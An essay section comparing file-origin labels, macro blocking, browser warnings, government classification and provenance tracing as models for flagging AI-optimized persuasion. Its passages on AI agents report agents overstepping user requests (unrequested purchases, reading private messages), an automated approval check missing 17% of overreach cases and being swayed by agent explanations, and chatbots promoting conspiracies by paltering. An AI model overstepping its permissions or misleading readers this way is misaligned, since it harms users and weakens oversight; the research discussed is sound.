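Software that reads a campaign's article for someone is still rare, but hundreds of millions of people already use a system that tracks the origin of untrusted material. When someone downloads a file, Windows attaches a hidden label called the Mark of the Web, and how cautiously other programs open the file depends on that label. Microsoft introduced the label in 2004, so there has been plenty of time to see how files lose it and how people respond to its warnings.

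### A zone number on every download

Browsers add the mark when they save a download, and Outlook adds it when someone saves an email attachment (Stevens, 2025, *Mark of the Web*). The mark is stored in hidden data that NTFS, the usual format for Windows disks, can attach to a file. Its main entry is a number for the zone the file came from. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* lists five zones: 0 for the computer itself, 1 for an organisation's internal network, 2 for trusted sites, 3 for the internet and 4 for restricted sites. By default, only files from zones 3 and 4 get a mark.

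The label is coarse, so a tax form from a government website and a virus from a criminal's server both get a 3. So many documents on a home computer come from the internet that blocking every marked file would make the machine useless. Programs therefore restrict only some of what a marked file can do.

SmartScreen, a filter built into Windows, compares a marked program with a list of well-known programs. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1553.005 Mark-of-the-Web Bypass Mappings*, it stops a program that isn't on the list and warns the user. This catches new viruses, but also new programs by honest, unknown developers. A filter that judged arguments by familiarity would have the fault Dai feared in Christiano's message filter.

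Word and other Office programs open a marked document in Protected View, a read-only mode that isolates the document from the rest of the computer. A yellow banner has a button for leaving this mode. To remove the mark itself, the user opens the file's properties and ticks a box labelled "Unblock". The user can therefore endorse a file without checking it or knowing anything about it, whereas Perl requires at least a pattern match.

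Apple's macOS has had a similar label, the quarantine attribute, since 2007. Browsers and mail programs attach it to downloads. When the user first opens a quarantined program, a component called Gatekeeper checks it for a signature from a developer registered with Apple and, since 2019, for proof that Apple has scanned it for malicious code. Until 2024, users could override Gatekeeper by Control-clicking an unapproved program and choosing to open it, but now they have to find a button in the system settings.

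### Where files lose the mark

text/plain's *Mark-of-the-Web* (2022) advises programmers that any program that saves files from the internet must make sure they carry the mark, and that programs that open files should consider treating marked ones with more care. Windows can't force either kind of program to follow this advice. A file stays protected only if every disk and program along its route keeps the mark and the program that opens it takes the mark into account.

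The mark exists only on disks formatted with NTFS, so a file loses it when someone copies the file to a memory stick that uses the older FAT32 format. The mark is also attached to the file as a whole, so a paragraph pasted into a new document doesn't carry it, much as pasted text loses its signed metadata.

Container formats, which pack several files into one, cause more trouble. The container may carry a mark, but some formats have nowhere to store one for the files inside, according to Red Canary's *Mark-of-the-Web Bypass*. Those files get the mark only if the program that unpacks them copies it from the container. The free archiving program 7-Zip added this feature in version 22.0, but SANS Internet Storm Center's *7-Zip & MoW* notes that users have to switch it on. Windows itself doesn't copy the mark to files from CAB archives, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Microsoft Windows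 CAB File SmartScreen Bypass Vulnerability* (2025). The group reported this to Microsoft in April 2024 and published it in August 2025.

Microsoft also leaves the mark off some files from the internet. When OneDrive, its cloud storage service, synchronises a folder to a computer, the files arrive unmarked. This is convenient for people's own documents, but a shared folder may hold files from someone else.

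If files pass through five programs that each keep the mark 90% of the time, about 59% of the files will still have it at the end. That is tolerable if the losses are accidental, but an attacker can test routes beforehand and choose one that drops the mark. A label on persuasive text would have the same weakness.

Attackers have also found ways to make Windows ignore its protections. On 10 February 2026, the US government's cybersecurity agency added six Microsoft flaws to its catalogue of those that attackers are exploiting, including one in Windows Shell, which handles the desktop and the opening of files, and another in MSHTML, an old component for displaying web pages (CISA, 2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Microsoft security advisory* (2026) also confirms the attacks, and The Hacker News (2026) links these two flaws to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. Microsoft's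 first repair of the Shell flaw was incomplete, and attackers exploited the gap it left.

In October, Microsoft fixed a third exploited flaw in Windows Shell. A specially made file could arrive by email or chat, and opening it skipped the warning, Protected View or block that the mark would normally trigger (Zorz, 2026, *Microsoft fixes exploited Mark of the Web bypass vulnerability (CVE-2026-96951)*). Microsoft had closed another way around the mark in January (Underhill, 2026, *New Windows Flaw Lets Attackers Bypass Mark of the Web*) and published an advisory on yet another in June.

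One of the six flaws in the February notice was in Word, and CISA calls it "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision". A person who reads an article to decide whether to trust it does something similar, because they rely on the untrusted text to make the decision.

### The button that switched macros on

Macros are small programs inside Office documents that automate tasks such as filling in a monthly report, but criminals have long used them to install malware. For years, Office disabled macros in marked files and showed a banner with an "Enable Content" button. Clicking it ran the macros and made Office trust that document from then on. Attackers used the text of the document to persuade readers to turn off this protection, for example by claiming that the contents would not display until they clicked the button.

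Administrators could already block these macros completely, but the setting was off by default, as the security company Sophos pointed out in 2022. That year Microsoft announced that it would turn the block on for everyone. The new banner has only a link to an article about the risk, with no button for enabling macros. A user who still wants to run them has to find the "Unblock" box in the file's properties.

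The change reached preview users on 12 April 2022. Microsoft paused it in early July after customers complained and resumed it on 27 July, as reported in Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default*. The change reached Microsoft Project, the last program on the list, in August 2024. Office on Macs, phones and the web has not changed.

The security company Proofpoint counted about 66% fewer email campaigns with macro attachments in June 2022 than in October 2021. Most users didn't have the new default yet, so attackers seem to have moved in advance. Microsoft had also disabled an older kind of Excel macro in January, so it's hard to say how much of the fall each change caused. Over the same months, campaigns that used container files or shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. The block therefore made macro attachments much less attractive and sent attackers towards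 other methods, including containers that dropped the mark. These counts don't show whether fewer people got malware.

The block was practical because most people never need to run a macro from a stranger. Organisations that do can approve a publisher's digital signature or designate a folder as a trusted location. Trusting a folder is risky because macros run in any document saved there, whoever wrote it. Office also still trusts documents whose macros the user enabled under the old rules, so the new default did not correct past mistakes.

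### What people do when a browser warns them

Security specialists used to assume that almost everyone ignores warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, tested this by recording how Firefox and Chrome users responded to 25.4 million warnings in May and June 2013. Some warnings were about sites that spread malware or steal passwords. Others, known as SSL warnings, appeared when the browser couldn't confirm that it had a private connection to the right website.

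| Warning | Share of warnings that users clicked through |
|---|---|
| Internet Explorer, dangerous download (figure from a Microsoft employee) | Under 5% |
| Firefox and Chrome, malware and password theft | 9–23% |
| Firefox, SSL | 33% |
| Chrome, SSL, in 2013 | 70% |
| Chrome, SSL, after a later redesign | 38% |

People had good reason to take the malware warnings more seriously than the SSL warnings, because malware warnings were almost always correct, while a harmless but badly configured website could set off an SSL warning. That difference can't explain why Chrome's users clicked through SSL warnings twice as often as Firefox's. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one. Firefox also remembered the user's decision by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit, so someone who regularly used one misconfigured site could add dozens of ignored warnings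 to Chrome's total. In a later experiment, differences in the warnings' design accounted for a third to a half of the gap.

Laboratory studies had found much higher click-through rates, from 55% to 100% of participants in one of them. When another team repeated that study, more than 40% of participants said that being in a laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. The paid participants in the experiments on persuasion labels may have had similar reasons to carry on.

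Google then tried to write a better SSL warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues wanted people to understand the danger or at least turn back. They removed the technical terms, shortened the text and tested it with 7,537 survey responses, but understanding barely improved. The new page also had a bright blue button for returning to safety and hid the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". After its release, the share of warnings that people obeyed rose from 37% to 62%.

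A passive notice, which leaves the page usable, stops far fewer people than a warning that blocks the page. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment by Serge Egelman and colleagues in which 60 people received fake emails from shopping sites. The emails fooled 90% of those who saw a passive warning in Internet Explorer, 45% of those who saw its full-page warning, and nobody who saw Firefox's. The groups were small, but the differences between them were large. The European Union's "AI" icon is a passive notice, and so are most of the labels researchers have tried on persuasive messages.

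Copying Chrome's blue button for articles that carry a persuasion label would be a problem because the safe choice isn't known in advance, as it was for Felt and colleagues. Turning back from a suspicious connection does little harm, even when the alarm is false, but a reader who turns back from a sound argument may be left with a mistaken belief.

### The second time and the fiftieth

People also respond less to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. In a 2015 brain-scan study by Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues, activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply the second time someone saw the same warning and kept falling after that. Changing the warning's appearance slowed the decline.

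It is understandable that users become habituated to these warnings. Suppose one marked file in 10,000 is harmful and someone opens ten marked files a day. They will open a harmful one about once every three years on average, and if every file produces a warning, 9,999 of every 10,000 warnings will be false alarms. The EU's exemption for reviewed articles spares readers some of the similar false alarms that AI labels would produce.

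Windows Vista, released to the public in 2007, made the problem familiar to almost everyone with a PC. Its User Account Control feature interrupted users to ask for permission whenever a program tried to change important parts of the system. Sara Motiee, Kirstie Hawkey and Konstantin Beznosov studied 45 Windows users in 2010 and found that 69% did not use the feature correctly. All 45 worked from an administrator account, where approving a request takes only a click. The requests were also hard to judge, because legitimate and malicious installers can request the same permission.

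AI agents have brought these prompts back. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

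Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, so people protecting their own files might do better.

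Actual users were much more critical when Claude Code asked them to approve a whole plan. They rejected 39% of plans, although some of those rejections may just have been requests for a different plan. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to have an opinion about. This suggests a reader might pay more attention to one label on a campaign's entire website than to a label on every paragraph.

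Many people switch off constant permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, for instance because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust when it may only be habit or fatigue. It suggests that prompts show whether an action can be undone.

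### Rules made in advance

If people decide badly when a prompt interrupts them, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

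One group approved or refused every action. Another set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The group that set rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided every case.

This was because the rule-makers had committed to very little. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was about to act. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came up, while the other group approved 40%. Part of that gap is a selection effect, since people who had chosen "never" no longer saw those requests. But the overall result was still worse, even counting everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps making a rule reassured people that they had already been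 careful. They felt no less in control than the other group. Yan recruited some of the rule-makers later than everyone else, so the exact difference is uncertain.

Readers who could set rules for persuasive content would probably also choose "ask", because it sounds like the moderate option. But the prompt would usually have to show an article's headline, so readers would see some of the content before deciding whether to open it.

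Better tracking could at least reduce the number of questions users are asked. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *RTBAS* that label creep makes approval fatigue worse, because more labels mean more requests. Their system works out which earlier text an action depends on, and asks the user only if using that text would break the rules because it is untrusted or private. On a standard test, it stopped all the targeted attacks, and the agent completed only 2% less of its work under attack. The user still decides the doubtful cases, which are the hardest to judge.

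Even attentive reviewers can miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked the work of AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident whether they found the defects or missed them. Someone who fact-checks an accurate but one-sided article can similarly miss what it leaves out.

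Anthropic's automated check gives the model that approves or blocks an agent's actions only the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. It leaves out the agent's explanations and the files and web pages the agent has read, because either could persuade the model to make a bad decision. When the engineers included that material, the check did worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Even without it, the check missed 17% of them, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Leaving the material out also removes some evidence of where information came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the check can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a search or made it up.

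An assistant that protects a reader could apply this idea to messages that ask for something. It could look only at the request, such as a $50 donation to a group the reader has never heard of, and ignore the reasons offered for it. This wouldn't work for an article that only tries to change the reader's mind, because it contains no request.

### A document can stay closed

Protected View is a good defence for the computer because Word can display a document without running its macros, so a malicious macro in an invoice stays harmless while someone reads it. But a pamphlet written to turn its readers against their neighbours can do its harm just by being read, and Protected View still displays it, with only a yellow banner above it as another passive notice.

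Text that the reader hasn't seen is the counterpart of an unopened file. LessWrong's collapsible sections come close to this, and a browser could cover marked passages on other sites until the reader chooses to look. The history of macros suggests that the browser should cover these passages by default, make the cover take some effort to remove, and keep the category narrow. If it covered everything that an AI had helped to write, people would be uncovering text all day and would soon do it without thinking, as they did with "Enable Content". Covering only text that a sender had selected for its persuasive effect would be less tiresome, but it would depend on an honest record of that selection.

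A cover would also appear too late to hide a headline in a phone notification, and it could not block a remark from a friend.

Macro blocking disables one dangerous feature and leaves the rest of the document readable. An email program could similarly disable the donation button and petition form in a message marked as optimized persuasion until the next day. The reader would still take in the argument, but would have a night's sleep, and perhaps a conversation with someone who disagreed, before acting on it. This might prevent some donations people would regret, but it would do little for voters, who often already have weeks between reading an argument and casting a ballot.

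## Government secrecy labels and the cost of removing them

An official can add a secrecy label to an American government document in seconds, but removing it can take decades. A Windows user, by contrast, can remove the mark from a downloaded file by ticking a box. Governments have used information-flow rules on a large scale for longer than anyone else, so their records are the best evidence of what happens when labels are much easier to add than to remove.

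### No reading up, no writing down

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE worked out rules for doing this safely. Every file has a level, such as Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and so does every running program. If $L$ stands for the level, a program $s$ may

$$\text{read file } o \text{ only if } L(o) \le L(s), \qquad \text{write to file } o \text{ only if } L(s) \le L(o)$$

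The first rule, "no reading up", is what most people expect from a clearance. The second, "no writing down", guards against the user's own software. A loyal officer with a Secret clearance may run a program containing code, hidden there by an enemy, that copies Secret files into an Unclassified file. The second rule blocks the copy, even if the officer never learns about the code.

Under these rules, information can only move upwards. Suppose a captain starts a supply plan from an Unclassified road map. She has to save the plan as Secret when she adds a Secret list of fuel depots, and as Top Secret when she adds a sentence from a Top Secret satellite report. If she deletes that sentence, the plan stays Top Secret, because she may have moved a depot based on what she read, which the computer can't detect. If a colleague copies the road map out of the plan, the copy is labeled Top Secret too,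 even though the original map is Unclassified.

A 1969 rule had an even stronger effect. It raised each file a user opened to the highest classification of any file open at the time, so an Unclassified dictionary became Top Secret once someone used it to check the spelling in a Top Secret briefing.

### Programs that may break the rules

Strict secrecy rules make some ordinary work impossible. A Secret computer that receives an Unclassified file can't confirm that it arrived, because the rules forbid sending information to a lower level. Designers therefore exempt certain "trusted" programs, such as those that make backups or lower a file's level. "Trusted" means that security depends on these programs, whether or not they are reliable. A mistake in one of them can leak anything it handles, so each must be examined unusually thoroughly.

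A computer called a guard inspects each transfer between networks. If the message has a fixed format, such as a report of a ship's position, software can check every field, delete the name of the sensor and round the coordinates. The US Navy has used a guard called Radiant Mercury for this since the 1990s. Free text is harder, because a sentence can reveal a secret without containing a suspicious word, so a person usually has to read it first. FIDES, the Microsoft system for AI agents, similarly lets a true/false answer through more easily than a paragraph.

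Operating systems built around these rules never found a large market. Digital Equipment Corporation worked on one for most of the 1980s but cancelled it in 1990, while customers were already testing it, because too few wanted it. Such systems took years to build and evaluate, and by then ordinary computers had better features. Some versions of Linux still include multilevel rules, but few organisations outside defence and intelligence switch them on.

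Most agencies found it simpler to buy a separate computer and network for each classification level. Staff then had to move data between them, often on discs. In 2010, the army analyst Chelsea Manning used discs to take hundreds of thousands of documents from a Secret network. The Defense Department afterwards disabled writing to removable media on most of that network's computers. It told the Senate in 2011 that about 12% of them could still write to removable media because people needed this for their work.

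### Labels that spread by email

Only 1,661 American officials had the authority in fiscal year 2024 to decide that new information is secret, which is called original classification. Anyone with a clearance who summarises, quotes or forwards secret material must pass on its label, which is called derivative classification. In effect, they apply Denning's combination rule by hand.

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises the system. The 2004 figures below come from ISOO's *Report to the President 2004*. The 2017 figures appear in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026.

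| Fiscal year | Original decisions | Derivative decisions | Derivative decisions per original one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 351,150 | 15.3 million | 44 |
| 2017 | 58,501 | 49 million | 838 |

The number of new secrets officials created fell by five-sixths, yet the number of labels inherited from existing secrets more than tripled. Changes in how agencies count, particularly for email, may explain part of the rise. There is no later government-wide count because the agencies' data were so inconsistent that the Information Security Oversight Office stopped publishing one.

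ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes one agency that reported creating hundreds of classified documents, most of which turned out to be email replies or forwards. Across five agencies, inspectors examined 161 documents and found errors in 34% of them. The most common error was citing "multiple sources" for the label without listing them. Without that list, someone who later wants to remove the label has no record of why it is there. A label on persuasive text would have the same problem if it recorded only that some source had been untrusted.

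### Fourteen decisions and 1,200 appeals

Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular classified document. The agency has a year to decide, and another 180 days if the requester appeals. The requester can then appeal to an interagency panel, whose rulings only the president can overturn. In fiscal year 2024, the panel decided 14 appeals, closed 44 that were invalid or withdrawn, and received 34 new ones, a net reduction of 24. About 1,200 appeals were waiting, so clearing the backlog at that rate would take 50 years.

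Over 1,200 cases were still before the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Under new procedures from ISOO (2026), the panel can send such a case back to the agency, which then gets another year, or another 180 days if it was late with an appeal. The procedures set no penalty for missing the deadline again, although LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) had called for penalties when agencies are slow to give the panel records. ISOO's *ISCAP Appeals 2015-053, 2012-132, & 2013-026* mentions appeal 2008-026, presumably filed in 2008. The panel released the 38 documents in that appeal, dating from 1950 to 1975, on 31 August 2026.

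Many of the disputed labels are unnecessary by the time the panel considers them. In 2024 the panel ruled on 33 documents in 14 decisions, releasing 20 in full and 6 in part. But people tend to appeal when they expect to win, so this doesn't show that four-fifths of all secret documents could be released.

Part of the delay comes from combining sources. A file that draws on three agencies' secrets may need approval from all three. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that the National Archives can't declassify other agencies' records in its own collection. It has to send them back to those agencies, which may refer parts of them to others. The CIA may overrule a release that the State Department has approved.

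Agencies also have few people to do the work. They reported the equivalent of 1,384 full-time declassification staff in 2024. If every derivative decision from 2017 needed a review, each staff member would have about 35,000 to review, though many of those decisions concern emails that nobody will ask to see. The State Department told a public meeting in 2024 that it had too many diplomatic cables for human review alone. By June 2024, it had put 450,000 cables through a process in which AI assists the reviewers.

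The total cost is unclear. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations alone in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and ISOO couldn't tell whether the spending or only the accounting had changed. Excessive secrecy also interferes with security work. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a discussion of how chronic over-classification slows intelligence sharing.

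### Why officials keep the label on

An official who releases a real secret may lose their job or go to prison. Under the executive order on classification, officials can also be punished for unnecessary secrecy, but they rarely are. Suppose an official expects a wrongful release to hurt them 100 times as much as a wrongful refusal. If they consider only their own interests, they will release a document only when its chance of causing harm is below 1 in 101. If a wrongful refusal wouldn't hurt them, they will release only documents that carry no risk.

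The Knight First Amendment Institute proposes fining the leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify and paying staff who successfully challenge a label. The payments would give staff a reason to object, but proving that a label was unnecessary would still be hard without a clear definition of damage to national security, which the institute also wants Congress to provide.

### When the danger comes from outside

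Secrecy rules are meant to stop information from leaving a protected area, but a quarantine on persuasion has to stop influence from entering one. This requires reversing Bell and LaPadula's rules, as Biba's model does, and removing a label means endorsing the text instead of declassifying it.

Endorsement can be easier than declassification in one respect, because checking an untrusted claim can make it trustworthy, while checking a secret doesn't make it less secret. For example, a reporter who receives a campaign's article about a dangerous junction can discard it and get the accident figures from the police. Her figures then rest on police records, whatever the campaign intended. But the campaign's choice of topic may still influence her, particularly if it left out a more dangerous junction nearby.

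Reviewers may also face different incentives from classification officers. A leaked secret can cause a scandal, but a reviewer who wrongly endorses a manipulative article may never hear about it, because the readers it misled don't know they were misled. The sender of a wrongly blocked article will complain. Reviewers on a discussion platform might therefore release too much. If the law made them personally liable for manipulation, they would probably hold back anything doubtful, as classification officers do.

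### Grades, expiry dates and samples

Label creep would be severe if one label covered every text an AI had helped produce. Suppose 95% of articles carry the label, and one article in 100 is optimized persuasion. Even if every optimized article is labelled, the label should raise a reader's suspicion only from 1% to 1.05%. AI agents face a similar problem. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* that label creep may make agents unusable without safe rules for removing labels.

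Grades could help by separating an AI that corrected the spelling from one that wrote the text, and both from a system that chose the text for its persuasive effect. But the American government's experience with a lower grade is discouraging. In 2010, a presidential order created "controlled unclassified information" to replace agencies' own labels for sensitive material that isn't secret. Agencies had until the end of 2020 to adopt a policy for it. By the end of fiscal year 2024, only half had finished, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence expected to need until the end of 2029. Will (2026) reported in *Government’s landlord scrutinized for its handling of sensitive contracting information* that an inspector had found that staff at the government's property service "lack a clear understanding" of the requirements for sensitive information.

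A lower grade can also become more restrictive over time. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* describes a plan to let the defense secretary withhold material that has only this lower grade. Officials have reason to choose a high grade to protect themselves, but a campaign grading its own persuasive articles would choose the lowest grade it could defend.

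Expiry dates remove labels without anyone having to decide. According to infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012), 70% of original classification decisions in fiscal year 2011 set labels to last ten years or less. But a document with several sources takes the latest of their expiry dates. If 70% of sources expire within ten years, a document that draws on five unrelated ones has a 17% chance ($0.7^5$) of expiring that soon. Most older records are due for automatic declassification after 25 years, but agencies can get exemptions, and ISOO (2026) has published a list of those approved at 25, 50 and 75 years.

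Expiry dates make more sense for labels on people than for labels on texts. If a system marked people as influenced by a persuasive chatbot, it could reasonably drop the mark after a year, since most of the effect that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured had faded by then. The article or chatbot would still affect a new reader as much as before, so its label should stay.

Auditors can check a sample of documents instead of reviewing all of them. ISOO aims to examine about 1% of the derivative documents at each agency it inspects. If the 161 documents it reviewed in 2024 had been a random sample, the true error rate would probably lie between 27% and 41%. That range is precise enough to show that an agency needs better training or software. An auditor could likewise check a sample of a campaign's messages against the logs of how the campaign selected them.

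However, sampling works best against large campaigns and can't protect the reader of a particular message. An auditor who checks 1% of messages has a 63% chance of finding at least one of 100 manipulative ones, but only a 1% chance of finding a lone manipulative letter to a legislator. To deter a sender who cares only about expected gain, the fine for that letter would have to be about 100 times what the sender hoped to gain.

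## A proposed tool that traces each claim to its evidence

Sampling can't protect the reader of one particular letter, but that reader could check the letter's evidence instead of its author. In *Design Sketches* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies how society can prepare for advanced AI, describes software that would do much of this checking automatically. Forethought calls the idea provenance tracing, where provenance means the evidence behind a claim, not who wrote the text or why.

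### From a sentence back to the data

The software would work in four steps:

1. It splits a document into single claims and tags each one as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion.
2. It follows the citations for each claim, then the citations in those sources, until it reaches the original data. Where the author cites nothing, it estimates the likely source.
3. It scores every link by the quality of the source, allowing for conflicts of interest and for groups of sources that only cite each other.
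4. It stores the results in a public database, where people can endorse or dispute any link.

Suppose an article claims that a third of a county's bridges are unsafe. The reader taps the sentence and sees that it came from a newspaper, which took it from a press release. The press release summarised an inspection of 12 bridges that found loose handrails on four of them.

A second tool, rhetoric highlighting, would underline loaded language, insinuation, selective quotation and misrepresented sources as a person reads. It would flag a crude pamphlet more easily than the fact-heavy arguments that Hackenburg and colleagues found most persuasive, because those arguments don't need loaded language.

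Forethought estimates the cost of highlighting for someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each page. If the software calls a language model five times per sentence and each call uses 1,000 tokens, an hour's reading takes 3 million tokens. In December 2025, Forethought estimated that this would cost at least $1, and possibly tens or hundreds of dollars with better models. The $1 figure corresponds to a price of about 33 cents per million tokens. For any model, the hourly cost is three times its current price per million tokens.

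| Price per million tokens | One person's hour of reading | One 40-sentence article | The article's cost per reader, with 10,000 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | $1 | $0.07 | Under a thousandth of a cent |
| $3 | $9 | $0.60 | 0.006 cents |
| $30 | $90 | $6 | 0.06 cents |

Even at the highest price in the table, a newspaper could afford to check its articles, because one check of each article serves all its readers. The cost of checking a private letter can't be spread this way, because the letter has only one reader.

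Forethought doesn't estimate the cost of provenance tracing, which could be far higher per claim than the cost of highlighting because citations branch. If every source cites three others, four levels contain 120 links. At 1,000 tokens per link, tracing 25 claims would use as many tokens as an hour of highlighting, although a shared database would avoid repeating the work. Errors also accumulate along a chain, so software that reads each link correctly 95% of the time gets all four links right only about 81% of the time.

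Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to building a tracer. It writes that early versions of the technology for assessing rhetoric exist, but are not part of a smooth reading experience. People have been trying something similar to provenance tracing by hand for longer. *Steps Towards an Infrastructure for Scholarly Synthesis* (2024) describes three years of work on "discourse graphs" with users of linked digital notebooks. In these graphs, researchers connect claims to the evidence for them. Forethought also suggests starting with scientific literature, partly because a tracer that covers only a few sources is of little use to the general public.

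### Text that nobody has labelled

A tracer doesn't need a watermark, a signature or an honest sender. It would follow the claim in Tom's forum post about unfair grading back to "a parent I know" and stop there, showing readers how little evidence the post offers. The result would be the same if a chatbot had written the post.

LessWrong, by contrast, requires a careful AI-written summary of ten good studies to go in a marked block, but not a person's careless summary of the same studies. A tracer would rate the careful summary higher. Forethought would give little trust to AI output that names no sources, but a person's unsupported claim deserves little trust too.

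### Two copies of the same essay

The principled objection to quarantining arguments by origin is that an argument's merit doesn't depend on who made it. Suppose a reader receives two identical essays, one written by a friend and the other chosen by a campaign's software from sixteen drafts. Their premises are equally true and support the conclusion equally well. A reader who accepts one and rejects the other seems to commit what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A quarantine would make that mistake a rule and withhold sound arguments from the people whose beliefs most need correcting.

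Experiments on conspiracy theories show a benefit we could lose under such a rule. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), believers explained a conspiracy theory and their evidence for it to GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with counterevidence tailored to them. A control group chatted about something unrelated. The counterevidence reduced belief in the theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

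*Science* attached a warning to the article in June 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

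In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) then tested whether it mattered who people thought they were talking to. They told some of their 955 participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was an expert. Everyone actually had a two-round chat with GPT-4o, which was instructed to lower their confidence in a belief. Confidence fell by 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and by 5 for other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscience. The label made no significant difference. Only 45% of the expert group clearly described their partner as human afterwards, and 21% suspected an AI, but excluding that 21% didn't change the result. The researchers measured belief only right after the chat, so their experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

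In the COVID-19 experiment by Ballot and colleagues, the AI label partly protected mistaken beliefs from good evidence, which also supports the objection. The chatbots in all these experiments were optimized to persuade, so a strict quarantine would have blocked them. It would also block newer versions, which can counter conspiracy theories while they are still emerging, according to *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026).

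### The same method in the other direction

People's indifference to the speaker is good only if the speaker is right. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Three of the four experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

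| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, people rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative than the one that debunked it, and about equally unbiased.

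Instructing the chatbot to be accurate helped a great deal, partly because it then refused to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points in those. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard version's. Some of its claims were still false, so the accurate ones may not account for all of that effect. But Costello and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can mislead by "paltering", which means using true statements to create a false impression. Fact-checkers can't catch paltering by checking statements one at a time, because each statement is accurate.

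Readers can't do all this checking themselves, either. The chatbots made about 12 substantive, checkable claims per conversation, and at three minutes each, checking them would take over half an hour.

### Ten true facts, five of them shown

Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its high street to cars, and ten facts are relevant.

| For closing the street | Against closing the street |
|---|---|
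| Cars injured 14 pedestrians there in five years | Bus journeys would take six minutes longer |
| Air pollution exceeds the legal limit | Twelve disabled parking spaces would go |
| Shops in one nearby town gained customers after a closure | Shops in another nearby town lost customers |
| A grant would pay 60% of the building cost | The paving would cost more to maintain |
| 58% of residents support the plan | 31 of the 50 shopkeepers oppose it |

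A reader starts undecided. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each fact in the left column doubles the odds that closing the street is right, and each fact in the right column halves them. With all ten facts, the odds are

$$2^5 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 1$$

so the reader stays at 50%. A campaign for the closure sends only the left column. The odds rise to 32 to 1, and the reader becomes 97% confident. A tracer would find a good source for all five claims and give each a high score.

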